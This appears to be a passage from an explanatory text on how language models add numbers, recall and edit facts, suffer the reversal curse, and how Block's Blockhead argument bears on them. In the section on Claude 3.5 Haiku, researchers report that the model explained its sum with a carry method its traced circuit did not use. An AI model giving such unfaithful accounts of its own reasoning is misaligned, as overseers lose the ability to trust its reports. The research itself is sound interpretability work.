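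Both descriptions also fit GPT-J's errors. Its wrong answers were 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. The answers that were 10 too small were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that forgotten carries were not the cause. The model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so it also strongly promotes the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. The vote table has the same weakness, since the rule about the last digit supports 148 and 168 as much as 158, and only the other rules separate them.

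The match is worse for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum explained less of what the model does. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the neurons Nikankin's team found in Llama3-8B look different from those in GPT-J. They think Llama likely uses modified algorithms, possibly because its MLPs have a different design. The table of rule types includes a neuron that detects answers divisible by 8. That neuron must use something besides the four circles, which put 96 and 196 at the same points because the numbers are 100 apart, even though only 96 is divisible by 8.

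The two papers therefore agree about much of what happens in GPT-J but differ on what to call it. Kantamneni and Tegmark present their result as evidence that models trained on general text learn real mathematical algorithms, while Nikankin's team sees a collection of rules rather than an algorithm. For Llama, the papers differ in substance, because the helix doesn't account for some of the rules that the model's neurons implement.

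### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, who studied the rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how it adds 36 and 59. They again used a cross-layer transcoder, the network that imitates the model's MLPs, and found two paths that run in parallel:

| Path | Features for the two numbers | Combined feature | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36, a number near 60 | add something near 36 to something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
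| Last digit | a number ending in 6, a number ending in 9 | add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The two paths together determine the answer, though neither is enough by itself. Of the numbers ending in 5, only 95 is within five of the rough estimate of 92, so the estimate can be wrong by several units without affecting the result.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that most people memorize. Lindsey's team found that it also helps in contexts that don't look like sums. For example, it activates just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected if the feature supplies the last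 digit. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration of about 39 minutes to a start at minute 6. These examples are evidence against the idea that the model merely stores the strings in which sums usually appear.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how the model computed the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before and no sign of a carried 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to compute them. The explanation shows that Haiku can describe the school method correctly, but it is not evidence that Haiku used it.

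The traced circuit is also limited evidence, because it describes the transcoder, which reproduces the model's activations imperfectly. Any link in the circuit therefore needs to be tested on the model itself. The change from 1995 to 1998 is such a test for the last-digit path.

### Can a heap of rules be an algorithm?

One side of the dispute holds that a system without a single procedure for addition doesn't understand it. Addition is one function that covers every pair of numbers, so someone who understands it can work out any sum, given enough time and paper. Rules about particular ranges and digits cover only the sums they happen to fit. Nikankin's team doesn't discuss understanding, but it contrasts the imperfect accuracy of the rules with the robustness of a real algorithm and doubts that any heuristic would generalize to all possible results.

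The other side points out that an exact method can look like a heap of rules when all of its steps happen at once. The school method has to go column by column because each carry depends on the column to the right. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take a new step for every column of a long number. Another exact method finds each carry directly from the digits, without working out the earlier carries first. A column receives a carry if the digits of some column to its right add up to at least 10 and those of every column in between add up to at least 9.

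In 357 + 248, the hundreds, tens and ones digits add up to 5, 9 and 15. The tens column receives a carry because 15 is at least 10. The hundreds column also receives one, because the 9 in the tens column passes the carry on. The answer is 605. Each column's carry can be found from these sums without first working out the other carries. For two numbers with n digits, this takes n(n + 1)/2 checks, which is 6 for three digits and 210 for twenty.

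A researcher who opened a network that worked like this would find 210 small rules, none of which does addition by itself. Yet together they always give the right answer, and one sentence can describe them all. Finding many neurons that follow local rules is therefore not evidence against an algorithm. The test is whether a short description generates the rules. Computer scientists use a similar standard. A circuit of fixed size can handle numbers only up to a certain length, so they say that a family of circuits carries out one algorithm only if a single program can write out the circuit for every length.

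This argument shows that a collection of rules could be an algorithm, but not that the rules in language models are one. The helix is the best candidate for a short description, but only part of that description is short. The formula for a neuron's signal is short, but it contains 27 numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted separately for each of 4,587 neurons, about 124,000 in all. A plain list of the answers to their 10,000 sums would be shorter. The fitted numbers may follow a pattern, as the neurons' phases did in the modular networks, where they were spread evenly around a circle. Finding such a pattern in GPT-J would make the case for an algorithm much stronger.

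A transformer trained only on addition can learn something closer to the exact method. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers with a fixed count of digits. The network split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit of the answer, and used different algorithms for different positions. It still had a high loss on one rare kind of sum.

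### What each view predicts

The views differ in the errors they lead us to expect:

| If the model uses… | On sums of familiar size | On longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| overlapping learned rules | nearly always right, with scattered errors of round amounts such as 10 | accuracy declines unevenly, depending on which rules happen to apply |
| an exact parallel method | always right | it fails suddenly at a certain length, or when a carry has to cross many columns |
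| the school method, one written column at a time | right, apart from occasional slips | errors increase slowly with the number of steps |

The results on short numbers fit the first row best. Llama3-8B makes errors on sums well inside its range, GPT-J's errors tend to be multiples of 10 and don't follow the pattern of carries, and all three models in the helix study did worse on larger numbers.

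If a model adds long numbers using only the two-path method, its errors should cluster in the middle digits. A rough estimate gives the first digits of the answer and a table of one-digit sums gives the last, but neither gives the middle ones. A carry can also change every digit. For example, 457,500 + 542,499 is 999,999, but adding 1 to the second number makes the sum 1,000,000. A model that writes its answer from left to right must account for that carry before it writes the first digit.

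The experiments on Llama, GPT-J and Pythia don't test these predictions, because the researchers chose sums whose answers fit into one token. The mechanism may also depend on how a model splits up numbers. Gemma 2 9B receives each digit as a separate token, so it must also combine them. Nikankin's team notes that such models might lead to different conclusions, since people's methods of addition also work on separate digits.

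Scattered errors on short numbers are better evidence against an exact method, because a circuit that adds exactly should be large enough to handle them. Failure on long numbers would not settle the dispute, since even an exact circuit of fixed size fails on numbers too long for it, as do people adding twenty-digit numbers in their heads.

### Sums in words and in code

A model that can add in one format should be able to add in others. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the rules depend on how the sum is written. They gave three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as bare sums, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much patching them affected the answer.

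The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then declined, so the formats seem to share a core of neurons, with other neurons specific to each format. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same types of rule in each format.

The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from a separate, worse circuit for word problems.

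The repair shows less than this figure suggests, because the patched neurons lie in the layers where the answer first becomes readable. The patch may simply copy the finished answer from one run to the other. The repair does show that these neurons can produce the right answer in a word problem if they are in the right state. The fault probably lies earlier, where the model finds the numbers and the operation and passes them on. As support, Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, which found that the attention paths that deliver the numbers in a bare sum were not enough for word problems and code.

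This resembles the taxi network that had a good map but lost track of its position. If a model can do a calculation in symbols, a wrong answer to the same calculation in a word problem is weak evidence that it can't do the arithmetic. The result extends the bag-of-heuristics explanation to new formats but not to larger numbers, since every answer was again a single token. It also doesn't show whether the heuristics follow a common plan.

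### Writing out the steps

All the circuits described here come from models that answered at once, the newest of which date from 2024. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a bag of heuristics has to handle different problems. A model that adds two twenty-digit numbers one column at a time only has to add two digits and a possible carry at each step, and there are 200 such combinations. Rules that are unreliable for large numbers may be very reliable for these, and the written text records the carry. The general procedure is then in the written steps, and the network has to follow it.

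Errors would still accumulate. A model that got each column right 97% of the time, Llama3-8B's accuracy when adding numbers up to 300, would get all twenty columns right only 54% of the time. At 99.9% per column, it would succeed 98% of the time. Long written sums therefore test both whether the model follows the procedure and how reliable its rules for small sums are.

A model that writes correct steps may have worked out the answer another way, as Haiku did. Haiku wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. When the steps come first, researchers can test whether the model uses them by changing a carried digit in the text and letting the model continue. If the next digit of the answer changes accordingly, the model is using the written carry.

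## Factual recall and the reversal curse

A model can get a sum right that it has never seen, but it can't work out from general rules that the Space Needle is in Seattle, so it must learn this from its training text. When it continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", people say that it knows where the Space Needle is. Knowing a fact usually implies being able to answer more than one question about it. Someone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can say both who Tereshkova was and who the first woman in space was. In 2023, researchers found that language models often learn to answer only one of two such questions. The way a transformer retrieves facts helps explain why.

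### From a name to an answer

To continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine a subject (Beats Music) with a relation (is owned by), and the two occupy different positions in the text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most in this process. They used a version of activation patching called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on each prompt. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers save its activations. In the next run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one of the saved activations. The indirect effect of that activation is

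IE = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring the output of one MLP at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

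Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the subject's name to the answer. They studied about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions over several layers. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but only in later layers. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation before the subject.

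To find out what information about the subject the model had gathered at the last token of its name, the researchers converted the activations there into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if they came from the final layer. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the outputs of the early MLPs to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs instead reduced it by less than 30%.

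Attention then picks out the property that the relation specifies. Among the tokens that the subject's activations promote, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average. In the attention output that reached the last position, it ranked first in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts. In some of these cases, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to the answer, so the network stores some facts in attention heads as well as in MLPs.

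This account covers only prompts that the models answered correctly, and almost a third of GPT-2's answers had no clear extraction step. The information attached to a name also consists of loose associations. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's activations promoted "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Whether the model answers correctly about Sukarno depends on how well the later layers choose among these associations.

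### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting single facts, with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the last weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key is the pattern of neuron activity when the model has just read a name, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers average the keys for "Space Needle" over several contexts to get k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, they replace W with

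W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records which patterns are common among keys. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the name now retrieves the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. In a standard test of 10,000 edits, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing.

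A successful ROME edit does not show that the fact was stored in the MLP that ROME changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to measure how important each layer of GPT-J was for 652 facts the model knew, then tried to overwrite each fact in different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

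Part of the explanation may be that the edits worked in nearly every layer. On a scale where 1 means that the new answer became certain, the average score was above 0.96 in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same lack of correlation for other editing methods and measures of success. When they changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing results did correlate with editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

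A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not that the same layer supplied the original fact. Many layers write to the same residual stream, so a strong enough signal from one layer can probably override the others. Tracing may still correctly identify which activations carry the information, because tracing and editing measure different things.

Researchers can also find the right layers without learning how they work. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer how the language model Pythia 2.8B looks up which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLP layers but could not explain how the neurons there turn a name into a sport. Athletes' names reveal little about their sports, so there may be no short rule to find, unlike in modular addition.

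### Learning a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, so that no model could have read about them before. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders, each in 30 paraphrases per order. The last group was there to show the model that such facts can be turned around. The researchers then asked about the facts that the model had seen in only one order. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

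| Example of a training sentence | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| The composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model never named Daphne Barrington, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. The same pattern appeared in smaller models, in Llama models, under different training settings, and with a much larger set of facts.

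The researchers also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. This experiment is less conclusive than the first because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and because the pairs included only parents GPT-4 had already named. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid revealing personal information, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

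There were good reasons to think the model failed because the reverse fact wasn't in the network. A model that knows an answer but phrases it badly or misunderstands the question should still give the right name a higher probability, as models often do in grammar tests, but GPT-3 did not. Logic wasn't the problem either, since a model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can infer "B is A". The paper's subtitle is "LLMs trained on 'A is B' fail to learn 'B is A'", but Berglund and colleagues noted that a model might infer something in training without stating it when asked.

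The recall mechanism makes this reading plausible. If a network retrieves facts by adding associations to a name, training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" should change what it associates with Daphne Barrington. Training adjusts the network only to predict the words that come next, so this sentence shouldn't also teach it to recall her name from the film's title. Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and cite as evidence that edits made with ROME don't carry over to the reverse direction either.

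### Training models to reverse facts

If the training method causes the reversal curse, other methods should reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a language model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved reversal by training models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. Neither result shows whether an ordinary transformer could learn to reverse facts on its own.

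Wang and Sun (2025) found that transformers can learn to reverse facts under artificial conditions. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, they represented every person and every relation with its own single vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained transformers on some facts in both directions and on others in only one, then tested the missing direction. The networks reached a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. (This measure is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so 1 is perfect.) When each person had a two-token name, like a first and last name, ordinary transformers scored 0.0%.

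Wang and Sun conjecture that the failure has two causes, one of which is inconsistency between a model's representations of the same person. A transformer represents a person it reads about in its lower layers and a person it is about to name in its upper layers, and nothing makes the two representations match. What the model learns about Mary Stone when her name is the answer may therefore not be available when a question begins with her name. This fits the finding by Geva's team that the model adds information to its representation of the subject in early layers and extracts the answer in late ones.

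The other cause is entanglement, or interference between people with similar names. Suppose that reading the names of a and b activates an MLP's neurons in the patterns α and β. After one step of training on both, the representation of a changes by

Δa = −η |α|² · ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) · ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. The first term is what the model should learn about a. The other is meant for b and affects a in proportion to how much the two patterns overlap. If the overlap α·β is half of |α|², a receives b's correction at half strength.

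To test the conjecture, Wang and Sun trained networks to predict the next person's internal representation instead of the name, which encourages consistency. These networks could reverse facts, but they did worse with more layers or when more people shared a first or last name. Adding a layer that keeps names separate improved them considerably. This is good evidence that both problems matter in their small networks, but weaker evidence about large language models. The researchers also had to build in knowledge of where each person's representation would be.

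Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the ordinary architecture and training method and only added sentences that seem to say nothing, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". A simplified version of their proof shows why this can help. Suppose a model stores the strength of the association between each name it reads and each name it might answer:

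| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Answers "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the lower left corner represents the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, and the other two 1s come from the identity sentences. No training sentence determines x, the association from Bob back to Alice. But training a model of this kind favors tables with a small nuclear norm, which for a two-by-two table is

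√(sum of the squared entries + 2 · |determinant|)

With the identity sentences, the norm is √(x² − 2x + 5) for x between 0 and 1. It falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so the table with the lowest norm includes the reverse association. Without those sentences, the two 1s they contribute become 0 and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is lowest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about who Bob's wife is.

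The researchers tried the recipe on Llama 3.2 1B with 100 randomly matched couples. Trained only on sentences like "The husband of Alice is Bob", the model answered none of the reversed questions correctly, but with the recipe it answered about 50% correctly. Simple identity sentences were not enough, and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked better than "The name of Alice is Alice". Such sentences also taught the model the shortcut of copying the name after "the wife of", so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the weight decay, and the researchers used the best value in their main experiments. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but 10% when they had three tokens, which is roughly what Wang and Sun's account would predict if longer names are harder to treat as a single person.

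Even a model that answers in both directions may not have a single representation of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two training methods that hide some words and make the model fill them in. On Berglund's fictitious celebrities, one method reached 86.4% on reversed questions, and the other, tested in a different model, reached 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the name at the start of a sentence, accuracy dropped to 0% for both. The methods worked only if the model had practiced producing that name from the rest of the sentence, which is close to practicing the reversed question. Ma's recipe also makes the model produce Alice's name, though never in response to Bob's.

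Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations from which the models produce the missing name in a fact and in its reverse. The two were far apart, in some cases about as far as the activations for unrelated facts. They also trained a probe to distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step to some other fact. For one method, the probe could not tell reversals from steps to unrelated facts, and for the other, it mostly confused them with steps to other facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries.

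This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers compared activations just before two different answers, so we should expect some distance between them, and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear connection. A more direct test would change the fact in one direction and check whether it also changes in the other.

### Stored but not recalled

The largest models may have a different problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ask whether a wrong answer means that a model never stored a fact or that it failed to retrieve it. Their test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They put questions about them to 13 models, eight times each, and gave every question q a grade:

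g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. Both tasks show the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact. In one, the model has to continue the text, and in the other it answers a question about what comes next. A model knows a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four of a set of questions without that text, two in the order of the Wikipedia sentence and two in the reverse order. The researchers test encoding without "thinking", meaning that the model may not write out intermediate steps, but they test knowledge both with and without it. This gives five possible profiles:

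| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

The study tests only behavior, so "encoded" means that a model can reproduce a fact in its original setting, not that anyone found the fact inside it. By this standard, the best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 25% to 33%. Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages are harder to recall than those from popular pages. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalls only 63.3% of the rare facts it encodes, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

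Reversed questions are also harder. GPT-5 directly answered 82.9% of the questions in the original order and 74% of the reversed ones. This gap is far smaller than in Berglund's experiment, probably because the training text states many Wikipedia facts in both orders. When the models chose from four answers, the gap disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate facts in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. According to Wang and Sun, *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) had already linked the curse to biases in how models recall facts.

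The multiple-choice result doesn't show that models store the reverse association. Suppose the question asks who played their first gig at the Boardwalk and the options include Oasis. The model can start from "Oasis", retrieve where the band first played, and compare this with the question, then do the same for the other options. A model that has stored only the original direction could therefore recognize the right answer to a reversed question without being able to produce it. This explanation is consistent with what Coda-Forno and colleagues found in smaller models.

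Thinking may help in a similar way. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from about 9 points to 2. Across the models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't directly know, compared with at most 20% of the facts that they didn't encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. But while thinking, a model could also answer a reversed question by using stored facts in their original direction, for example by listing bands from Manchester and checking where each first played.

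Researchers strengthened the defense of the taxi network by finding a working map inside it. A similar approach might show whether a model that fails a reversed question lacks the reverse association or fails to recall it. Researchers could apply the methods of Geva's team to such a question and see whether the activations at the end of "the Boardwalk club" promote "Oasis". If they do and the model still answers wrongly, the reverse association is there and recall has failed. If they don't, the model has probably stored only the association from the band to the club.

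### What knowing a fact requires

Under Calderon's definition of knowing, a model that can't answer the reversed questions doesn't know the fact. This seems too strict for people. Many fans can name a singer's hometown but couldn't name the singer if asked who comes from that town, and we still say they know where the singer is from. Berglund and colleagues note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backward than forward, and that psychologists have long found backward recall harder. These findings mostly concern memorized sequences and are only loosely comparable to facts about people. Berglund and colleagues know of no human asymmetry as stark as the one they found in models, where learning a fact in one order gave no advantage in the other.

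A weaker requirement is that someone who knows "A is B" must accept "B is A" when told it. Language models meet this requirement when "A is B" is in their prompt. Multiple-choice results suggest that the better models also meet it for many facts from training. They can do this by checking the fact in its original direction, but people may often do the same, and that seems a poor reason to say people don't know the fact.

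The direction in which a model can retrieve a fact matters more when it has to reason with that fact. Suppose a model has learned that X is 5, that Y is 3 and that X plus Y equals Z. It can retrieve 5 and 3 and add them, but later reasoning about Z will start from Z, so the model has to store 8 in a form that it can retrieve from Z. Wang and Sun found that standard transformers failed completely at this when the facts were stored in their parameters. A model that can retrieve facts in only one direction may answer direct questions perfectly and still miss conclusions that follow from those facts. It can avoid the problem by writing the facts out first, since it can reverse what it reads.

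Calderon's two notions differ most clearly in whether they require stable access. Completing a Wikipedia passage is a weak test of knowledge, because a model could do it by storing the text word for word, while answering correctly in four formats is a demanding test. A person with a name on the tip of her tongue would fail the four-format test, though she knows the name and may recall it a minute later. Calderon and colleagues compare her state to that of a model that recalls a fact only with thinking. The comparison supports counting at least some of these facts as known, particularly where the model reliably gets them right once it can think. The case is weaker if the model guesses the answer from related facts, which the researchers acknowledge may sometimes happen.

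How strict to be also depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. For many purposes, making the claim more specific is enough. GPT-4's answers supported the claim that it knows who Tom Cruise's mother is, but not the claim that it knows who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, although both claims concern the same family relationship.

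## Lookup tables, Blockhead and memorization in real networks

A model that has stored enough separate facts can answer many questions without connecting those facts. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case, a machine that stores a reply to everything anyone might say to it. Block used this machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, to argue that a system could converse sensibly about anything and still have no intelligence. Trained networks also store a great deal, which raises the question of whether any of them work the same way.

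### A table of every sensible conversation

Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to behave intelligently. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. But judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

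Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a stricter definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He said "capacity" because an intelligent person may be paralyzed or choose to act stupid.

He then described a machine that meets the definition. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour.

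Block says that Blockhead has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the behavioral definition of intelligence is wrong, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block calls this view psychologism, and it is a form of internal realism.

Psychologism allows an intelligent system to work differently from us. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out one kind of mechanism but allows many others, just as networks can use different algorithms to do modular addition.

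### Objections to the thought experiment

The table is far too big to build. Block guessed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, did a more detailed calculation. He limited the judge to messages of 500 characters made up mostly of the 10,000 commonest words, which still leaves about 10^367 possible messages at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being a tiny unit of distance from physics. With 50 exchanges, the table would need (10^367)^50 entries, or about 10^18,350. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, which seems to be a slip.)

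Block replied that he was refuting a definition, and that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. This reply works against the claim that intelligence is by definition the capacity to converse sensibly, but not against the weaker claim that everything in the actual world that can converse sensibly for an hour is intelligent. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot read Turing as making only the weaker claim.

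A defender of the definition could add that the system's resource needs must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block, who credits this proposal to Daniel Dennett, considered it an improvement but pointed out that it sets a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism.

One could also say that the table's replies show the intelligence of the people who wrote them rather than its own. Block agreed, and objected that the behavioral definition doesn't distinguish a machine's intelligence from that of its programmers. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man may play brilliantly, but his moves aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

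Block thought that a programmed machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would still have its own intelligence, much as children have theirs although their parents raised them. In his view, the lookup-table machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, though he admitted that he could not say much about what this consists of. He added in a footnote that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, with no one writing its replies. This matters for neural networks, because nobody writes the entries of whatever tables they contain.

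McDermott argues that our intuition about the table is unreliable. He imagines that researchers one day write a program that models a human mind and that we are willing to call intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by computing some results in advance and storing them. If an automatic procedure did this for every possible conversation, it would produce Blockhead's table without a team having to imagine the replies. McDermott concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credit to the original program. He thinks we overlook this because we focus on the trivial search program and ignore the table it searches.

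The argument makes it harder to be sure that the table is unintelligent, but it doesn't show that the table is intelligent. A program can lose a property through many small changes even if no single change removes it. The original program works out its reply during the conversation, whereas the table only retrieves a reply that the program worked out earlier. Block also doubted the argument's starting assumption that the original program is intelligent. He thought that a machine that deduced what you would say from a description of your psychology might simulate your thinking without itself thinking, though he conceded that his case was incomplete.

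*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* gives a different reply. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. If this is right, a careful enough observer could tell that the machine lacks intelligence without looking inside. Block had considered one such difference in behavior, that a machine with old recordings can't discuss this week's news. He answered that an intelligent person on a desert island couldn't either.

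### Why no network stores every answer

We can tell that a language model is not a complete table by counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

According to Millière and Buckner, the largest Llama 2 language model has 70 billion parameters. Even if every parameter could hold a complete reply, the model could cover only about one string in 10^83.

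Most of these strings are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only the meaningful ones. Block roughly guessed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. To store a reply to each, the model would still need to fit about 14,000 replies into each parameter, and for pairs of such sentences, more than 10^19. Its training text had 2 trillion tokens and therefore contained at most 2 trillion strings of 20 tokens, so nearly all possible inputs are new to it. A model that responds sensibly to a wide range of new inputs must therefore compress, meaning that it treats many different inputs alike in some respect. The only fact about the model's insides that this argument uses is the number of parameters.

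But compression can be very crude. A table of how likely each token is to follow every token has 50,000² entries, or 2.5 billion, and would fit easily into Llama 2. It can continue any string because it uses only the last token. ELIZA also had a reply to every sentence, including ones nobody had typed before. So the counting argument rules out Blockhead, but not a system that ignores most of its input. To rule that out too, we need evidence that the model's responses to new inputs are good and depend on the right parts of the input.

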